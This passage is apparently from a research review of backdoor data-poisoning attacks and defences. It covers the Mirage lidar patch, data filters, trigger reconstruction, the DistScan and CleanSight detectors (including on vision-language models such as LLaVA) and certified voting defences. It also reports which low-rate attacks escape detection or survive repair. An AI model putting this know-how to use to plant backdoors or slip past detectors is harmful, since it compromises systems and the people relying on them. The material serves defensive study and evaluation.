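Mirage, the attack by Parsons and Li, applies the idea behind Narcissus to lidar. The attacker adds a patch of points to some cars in the training data and leaves every box and label unchanged. The detector learns to associate the patch with cars. When a pedestrian or cyclist later carries the patch, the detector may report a car, miss the person, or in some scans report extra cars elsewhere.

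The attacker computes the patch on a surrogate model, 3DSSD, because it works directly on points. The victim models, PointPillars and SECOND, first sort the points into columns or cells. Moving a point slightly across a cell boundary changes their input abruptly, which makes it hard to calculate which way to move the points. Parsons and Li train 3DSSD on nuScenes, another driving dataset, then on cars from KITTI. They start with points scattered at random inside a small sphere and repeatedly move them to raise 3DSSD's confidence that a car is present.

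The patch made the PointPillars detector report the wrong class 73 percent of the time at a poisoning rate of 0.5 percent. The abstract doesn't say whether that rate is a share of cars or of scans. Elsewhere, Parsons and Li describe placing the object on "a small fraction of car instances", which suggests a share of cars. A rate of 0.5 percent of scans would be only about 19 of the 3,712 in the KITTI training set that Chaturvedi and colleagues used.

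This attack has a far lower budget than MOBA, and correct annotations as well, but the two success rates measure different things. Parsons and Li inserted their patch digitally and don't establish whether it would work as a physical object. The patch in their main illustration has 250 points at the centre of the person's box. A lidar would record that many points from a small object only at close range, and it can't record points inside a person's body.

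## Finding and removing a small number of poisoned examples

Poisoning fewer images makes them harder to find in the training data, but does much less to hide the backdoor once a model has learned it. Besides the checks designed for semi-supervised learning, lane detectors and point clouds, developers have general defences that look for signs of an attack in the training data, the training process, the finished model or the inputs it later receives. These defences rely on different signals, some of which weaken much faster than others as the share of poisoned images falls.

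### Filtering the training data

The best-known filters examine the features that a network trained on the suspect data computes for each image. When He and colleagues plotted these features for the BadNets and Blended attacks on CIFAR-10, most of the falsely labelled images formed a cluster apart from the genuine images of the target class.

Spectral signatures, a method from 2018, looks for such a cluster one class at a time. It finds the direction in which the features of that class vary most and removes the images that lie farthest along it. This works if the poison causes much of the variation. Let ε be the poisoned share of everything with the target label, and d the distance between the average poisoned and average clean features. The poison then adds this much variance along the line between the two averages:

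ε(1 − ε)d²

With 500 false airplanes among 5,500 images labelled "airplane", d, the distance between the mean features of the poisoned and clean images, has to be about 3.5 times the standard deviation of the clean features before the poison contributes more variance than the clean images do. With 20 among 5,020, it has to be about 16 times. Activation clustering, another method from 2018, divides each class into two groups and treats an unusually small group as suspect. It can also miss a small number of poisoned images, because splitting the clean images in half may give tighter groups than separating out 20 poisoned ones.

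Some filters can detect poisoned examples even when they are rare. In Huang and colleagues' CLIP tests, comparison with nearest neighbours exposed rare poisoned pairs, and this method works even when the poisoned pairs don't form a large group.

When poison is rare, even a good filter can flag mostly clean images. Suppose 20 of 50,000 images are poisoned and the filter wrongly flags 1 percent of the clean ones. It removes about 500 clean images to catch at most 20 poisoned ones, so at least 96 percent of the images it flags are clean. The number of flagged images doesn't reveal an attack either, because if the filter's errors are independent, chance alone makes that number vary by about 22, which is more than the poison adds.

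Removing 500 of 50,000 training images does a developer little harm. The poisoned images that a filter misses are a bigger problem. In *Pick your Poison*, Lukas and Kerschbaum (2023) tested BadNets on CIFAR-10. With 20 poisoned images, the backdoor worked on 99 percent of triggered images, and with 5 it still worked on 69 percent. A filter that caught 15 of the 20 would therefore leave a usable backdoor.

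### Changing how the model trains

Networks often fit poisoned images sooner than clean ones, because a trigger is easier to learn than the appearance of a dog. Anti-backdoor learning, introduced in 2021, uses this to find them. The developer sets aside the images whose loss falls fastest in the first epochs, typically about 1 percent of the data, and later trains the network to get those images wrong, which breaks the link between trigger and label.

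This signal should also weaken at low rates. With 20 poisoned images in 50,000 and batches of 128, only about one batch in 20 contains any poison, whereas at a poisoning rate of 10 percent an average batch contains about 13 poisoned images. The network therefore has fewer chances to learn the trigger early. If the developer sets aside 500 images, at least 480 are clean, so the later step mostly trains the network to misclassify clean images.

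It is also uncertain how well some defences work on larger datasets. Lukas and Kerschbaum noted in 2023 that researchers had used only datasets of fewer than 100,000 images to test defences that change the training process.

### Inspecting the finished model

A developer who inspects the model makes one decision about the model instead of 50,000 decisions about images, which avoids wrongly flagging large numbers of clean images. Inspection also works for someone who bought the model and never saw the training data. It relies on how strongly the model responds to a trigger, which depends only indirectly on the number of poisoned images.

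Neural Cleanse, from 2019, tries to reconstruct the trigger. For each class, it searches for a pattern p and a mask m such that most images x are assigned to that class after this change:

(1 − m)x + mp

The mask determines where the pattern appears and how strongly. Making a model classify any picture as an airplane normally takes a large change, but a small patch may be enough if the model has a backdoor. A class with an unusually small mask is therefore suspect. The search can go wrong even on a class with no backdoor. In one of Lukas and Kerschbaum's tests on CIFAR-10, it produced a pattern that looked like an airplane, so the model classified it as one.

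Yang, Miller and Kesidis (2025), in *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization*, tried to make detectors less likely to confuse healthy classes with backdoored ones. One detector they improved, MMBD, searches for an input that gives one class the largest possible margin over all the others. A backdoored class tends to reach an extreme margin because the search can use the trigger as well as the class's ordinary features. If the poison is rare, the trigger may add little, and a healthy class with distinctive features can reach a margin just as large.

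Their method, CSO, penalises inputs that resemble the class itself:

maximise over z: [g_t(z) − max over k ≠ t of g_k(z)] − λC_t(z)

g_k(z) is the model's score for class k on input z, C_t(z) measures how closely z's features match those of clean images of class t, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Once the penalty suppresses the ordinary features, little can raise a class's margin unless the class has a backdoor, in which case the trigger still can. CSO needs about ten clean images per class.

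To make detection hard, each attack was tested at the lowest poisoning rate at which it still succeeded about 90 percent of the time. The table gives the CIFAR-10 results for the attacks that needed to poison less than 3 percent of the training data. A detection counts only if the detector also names the right target class. The chessboard trigger is a faint pattern over the whole image, the one-pixel trigger brightens a single pixel, and Bpp slightly reduces the number of colours.

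| Detector | Clean models passed | BadNets, 0.1% | Chessboard, 0.5% | One pixel, 0.5% | Bpp, 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 72% | 90% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| UNICORN | 52% | 54% | 52% | 38% | 40% |
| BTI-DBF | 0% | 72% | 100% | 100% | 6% |
| MMBD | 86% | 82% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| MMBD with CSO | 96% | 92% | 100% | 100% | 36% |

Fifty poisoned images were enough to plant the BadNets backdoor, but the best detector found it 92 percent of the time. The Bpp attack used 500 images and mostly escaped detection. Detection depends heavily on the type of trigger, and a low poisoning rate does not guarantee that a backdoor stays hidden. Each percentage comes from ten models tested five times, so small differences mean little.

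When Yang, Miller and Kesidis raised the poisoning rate to 10 percent, MMBD's detection rate on the Bpp attack rose from 0 to 66 percent, and from 36 to 88 percent with CSO. They also retested three other attacks at 10 percent, and detection mostly improved. The largest gain was on the label-consistent attack, where MMBD's detection rate rose from 30 to 78 percent. But those three attacks had started at 5 percent, so only Bpp went from below the 3 percent limit to well above it. At 10 percent, the label-consistent attack also has to poison its entire target class, which makes it unusually conspicuous.

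Results from different papers also suggest that detection is harder when less of the data is poisoned. UNICORN reported detecting 95 percent of BadNets attacks at a 5 percent poisoning rate, compared with 54 percent here at 0.1 percent.

Optimised triggers are harder to find. MMBD succeeded 16 percent of the time on Narcissus at its original settings, and CSO raised this to 56 percent. Detection also fell when the backdoor worked on only one source class, and fell further when the attacker mixed mislabelled and correctly labelled poison.

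### Inspecting object detectors

Methods built for classifiers don't transfer well to object detectors, which make thousands of predictions per image. *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses those predictions to detect backdoors. A detector proposes many boxes and then discards duplicates. Before it discards them, the classes it predicts on clean images tend to occur in roughly the same proportions as in its training data. A backdoor can distort these proportions even when no trigger is present.

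Their method, DistScan, counts the predicted classes over a small clean set and computes

D = JS(B, R)

where B lists the share of predictions in each class, R lists the shares in the training data, and JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when the two match. If D exceeds a threshold, DistScan flags the model. It doesn't need the model's parameters, but it does need the class counts of the training set.

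The main test of DistScan used 288 YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN models trained on VOC and COCO. A quarter of the models were clean. The backdoors in the rest made objects disappear, changed their classes or filled the scene with objects that weren't there, always across the whole image. DistScan classified 97 percent of the models correctly on average. ODSCAN, which tries to reconstruct a local trigger, classified every model as clean.

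It is unclear whether any of these models had less than 3 percent of their data poisoned. Wang, Zhao and colleagues drew each model's poisoning rate at random from a preset range, but their description of the pool doesn't specify it. They also kept only models whose average precision on triggered images fell below 5 percent, which would tend to exclude weak attacks with little poison. Their results also call for caution because they set the method's threshold to the value that gave the highest accuracy on the same models.

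The signal is probably weaker at low poisoning rates. An attacker who relabels 1 percent of the objects changes each class's share of the training labels by at most one percentage point, which might be hard to distinguish from ordinary variation between models. DistScan did less well on a further 360 models, which included subtler attacks from *BadDet* and two more detector designs, with an average AUC of 0.87. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen backdoored model gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing would give 0.5.

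### Checking inputs when the model is in use

The last chance to detect an attack is when someone presents the trigger. *Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduces CleanSight, a check for vision-language models. These models divide a picture into small patches and assign an amount of attention to each patch and each word. In backdoored models, the trigger draws attention away from the words of the question.

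CleanSight measures this in three of the model's middle layers, separately for each of the parallel attention units called heads:

S = attention to the image / attention to the question

CleanSight compares an input's ratios with those from 200 clean examples. If the input is farther from the average than 99 percent of the clean examples, CleanSight makes the model ignore the patches that drew the most attention.

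Zhang, Yang and colleagues poisoned half of the fine-tuning data in most of their tests, but they also tried lower rates on LLaVA-1.5-7B. The table shows attack success before and after the defence. ISSBA is a nearly invisible trigger that differs from image to image.

| Poisoning rate | Poisoned examples out of 3,000 | BadNets | Blended | ISSBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1,500 | 100% → 0% | 100% → 0% | 98.8% → 0% |
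| 10% | 300 | 98.8% → 0% | 92.6% → 0% | 37.1% → 0.03% |
| 1% | 30 | 100% → 0% | 87.5% → 2.7% | 57.0% → 2.3% |
| 0.1% | 3 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

With 1 percent of the training data poisoned, CleanSight still detected at least 97 percent of triggered inputs. At 0.1 percent, which was only three examples, none of the backdoors formed. This doesn't show that poisoning 0.1 percent of a much larger dataset would be harmless.

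The BadNets result also helps explain why the patch mostly failed on the same model in *BackdoorVLM*, even with 200 poisoned examples. *BackdoorVLM* varied the patch's position in the image, whereas Zhang, Yang and colleagues always put it in the upper left, which apparently made their 30 poisoned examples more effective than the 200.

CleanSight's signal still worked when 1 percent of the training data was poisoned because it measures the trigger's effect on the model, which remains strong in any working backdoor. Zhang, Yang and colleagues also trained attacks to evade it, and these succeeded less than 8 percent of the time.

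At the 1 percent rate, CleanSight wrongly flagged between 1 and 7 percent of clean inputs, depending on the attack. If one input in 10,000 carries a trigger, a false alarm rate of 4 percent means about 400 false alarms for each real one. That would be too many for a person to investigate, but CleanSight only hides some patches and lets the model answer. Even when the researchers hid patches in every input, the BadNets model's score on clean questions fell only from about 63 to 52.

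### Guarantees from a vote

All these defences can fail against an attack their designers didn't foresee. In *Deep Partition Aggregation*, Levine and Feizi (2020) proposed a defence that comes with a proof and doesn't have to find the poison. The developer splits the training data into k parts, trains a separate model on each, and uses the answer with the most votes. A fixed rule assigns each example to a part based only on that example's content. Adding a poisoned image therefore affects only one model and changes at most one vote.

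Suppose the winning class has n₁ votes and the runner-up has n₂. The worst thing an attacker can do with one vote is move it from the winner to the runner-up, which narrows the margin by two. After q such moves, the winner is still ahead if

n₁ − q > n₂ + q

or, rearranged,

q < (n₁ − n₂) / 2

If 120 of 250 models answer "bird" and 101 answer "airplane", the margin is 19, and adding nine images cannot change the winning answer, whatever they contain. Altering an existing image counts as two changes, because it removes one example and adds another that may land in a different part of the training data, so the same margin protects against only four altered images.

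The guarantee also covers backdoors, since the developer can compute the margin for an image with a trigger as for any other. But the guaranteed answer is only the one that unpoisoned models would have given. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that this helps only if the trigger doesn't fool models trained on clean data.

The next table shows how many changes the method can withstand while still guaranteeing the answer on about half of the test images. The figure for label changes, which used 1,000 parts, comes from *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026). MNIST is a collection of handwritten digits.

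| Dataset | What the attacker changes | Number of changes | Share of training set |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Adds images | Over 500 | 0.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | Adds images | 9 | 0.018% |
| CIFAR-10 | Labels only | 392 | 0.78% |

Nine images would be enough to cover an attack that adds five, but the strongest selection and trigger methods use 20 or 25 on CIFAR-10. The much larger figure for labels assumes that the images are genuine, which lets every model learn its features from all 50,000 of them without labels. It therefore doesn't apply to an attacker who also puts a patch on the images.

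Splitting the data lowers accuracy because each model is trained on so little of it. With 1,000 parts, each model gets the labels of only 50 images, or about five per class. In Lukas and Kerschbaum's experiments, an ordinary network classified 95 percent of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, whereas the voting guarantee covers only about half of them when nine images are added. Using fewer parts makes each model more accurate but lowers the maximum guarantee, which can't exceed k/2.

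This trade-off may be unavoidable. If a model needs n examples to classify an image correctly, the developer can split N examples into at most N/n useful parts, and even a unanimous vote then withstands only about N/(2n) added examples. Wang, Levine and Feizi conclude that, if their lethal dose conjecture is true, this robustness is within a constant factor of the best possible. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) introduced Finite Aggregation, which gets somewhat stronger guarantees by using each example to train several models.

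The newest gains come from no longer assuming that one poisoned example can always flip a model's vote. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many false labels it takes to change each model's vote. Suppose ten models vote 8 to 2 for "bird". The standard formula guarantees the answer against only two false labels, since three changed votes would produce a tie. If changing any one model's vote takes at least 40 false labels, the attacker needs at least 120 to force that tie.

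On CIFAR-10, a defence that split the training data into ten parts and used this calculation withstood up to 26.5 percent more false labels at the median than one that used 1,000 parts without it. It also required training only a hundredth as many models. But the result covers only changes to labels, and the main calculation applies to idealised, infinitely wide networks.

Another approach adds noise during training to limit the influence of any single example. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) improves the guarantees from this training and extends them to attackers who alter both the training data and the test image. Its experiments again use MNIST and CIFAR-10, so web-scale collections are still far from having a useful guarantee.

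### Whether an attacker can stay hidden and survive repair

Lukas and Kerschbaum argue that researchers overrate the threat of poisoning because they test detection and repair separately. An attacker who uses very little poison may avoid detection, but the developer can then remove the backdoor easily. Using more poison makes the backdoor harder to remove but easier to detect. They consider an attacker who must avoid both detection and removal much less dangerous.

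They repair the model by continuing to train it on a small set of trusted images. One part of the loss keeps the parameters close to their old values, and another pushes the features of each class away from where they were. The trusted images contain no trigger, so the link between the trigger and the target class doesn't move with the features and tends to break. They detect a backdoor by searching for a pattern that fools the original model but not the repaired copy. This avoids patterns such as the airplane, which would fool both.

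The table shows four of the six attacks tested on CIFAR-10. The repair used 500 trusted images, or 1 percent of the training set, and was allowed to lower clean accuracy by at most 2 percentage points.

| Attack | Poisoned images | Success before repair | Detection AUC | Success after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 50 | 100% | 0.76 | 3% |
| Label-consistent | 500 | 98% | 0.68 | 1% |
| Reflections | 500 | 38% | 0.70 | 3% |
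| Warping | 500 | 29% | 0.65 | 4% |

Repair worked much better than detection. With five BadNets images, the detection AUC was 0.56, barely above guessing. With 20, it was 0.80, and adding more did not raise it much. Older repair methods did worse with the same trusted data. For example, BadNets still succeeded 69 percent of the time after fine-pruning.

The trade-off looks modest on CIFAR-10. Removing a backdoor planted with 10 images lowered accuracy by about 1 point, and removing one planted with 2,000 lowered it by nearly 2. Using 200 times as many poisoned images therefore made the backdoor only slightly harder to remove. For attacks that use few poisoned images, the more useful conclusion is that developers with trusted images should repair a model trained on scraped data even if they find nothing wrong with it.

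The ImageNet results support the argument more strongly. With 4,000 poisoned images, about 0.3 percent of the data, BadNets succeeded 97 percent of the time, and the AUC was 0.97. After repair with 1 percent trusted data, the attack still succeeded 20 percent of the time. Using 2.5 percent trusted data cut this to 4 percent, but someone has to check that those roughly 31,000 images are clean. Each repair figure comes from a single run.

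CLIP was harder to repair. With 1 percent trusted data, the method couldn't remove most of the backdoors within the 2-point limit, and removing some of them completely meant losing up to 8 points. Detection remained reliable, but a developer who detects a backdoor in a model of that size may be unable to remove it without a large drop in performance.

The six attacks also do not include Narcissus and Sleeper Agent, two of the stronger clean-label backdoors when few examples are poisoned. A poisoning attack that Lukas and Kerschbaum designed against their own defence survived repair but was easy to detect. Only an attacker who controlled the training produced a backdoor that survived repair and was hard to detect.
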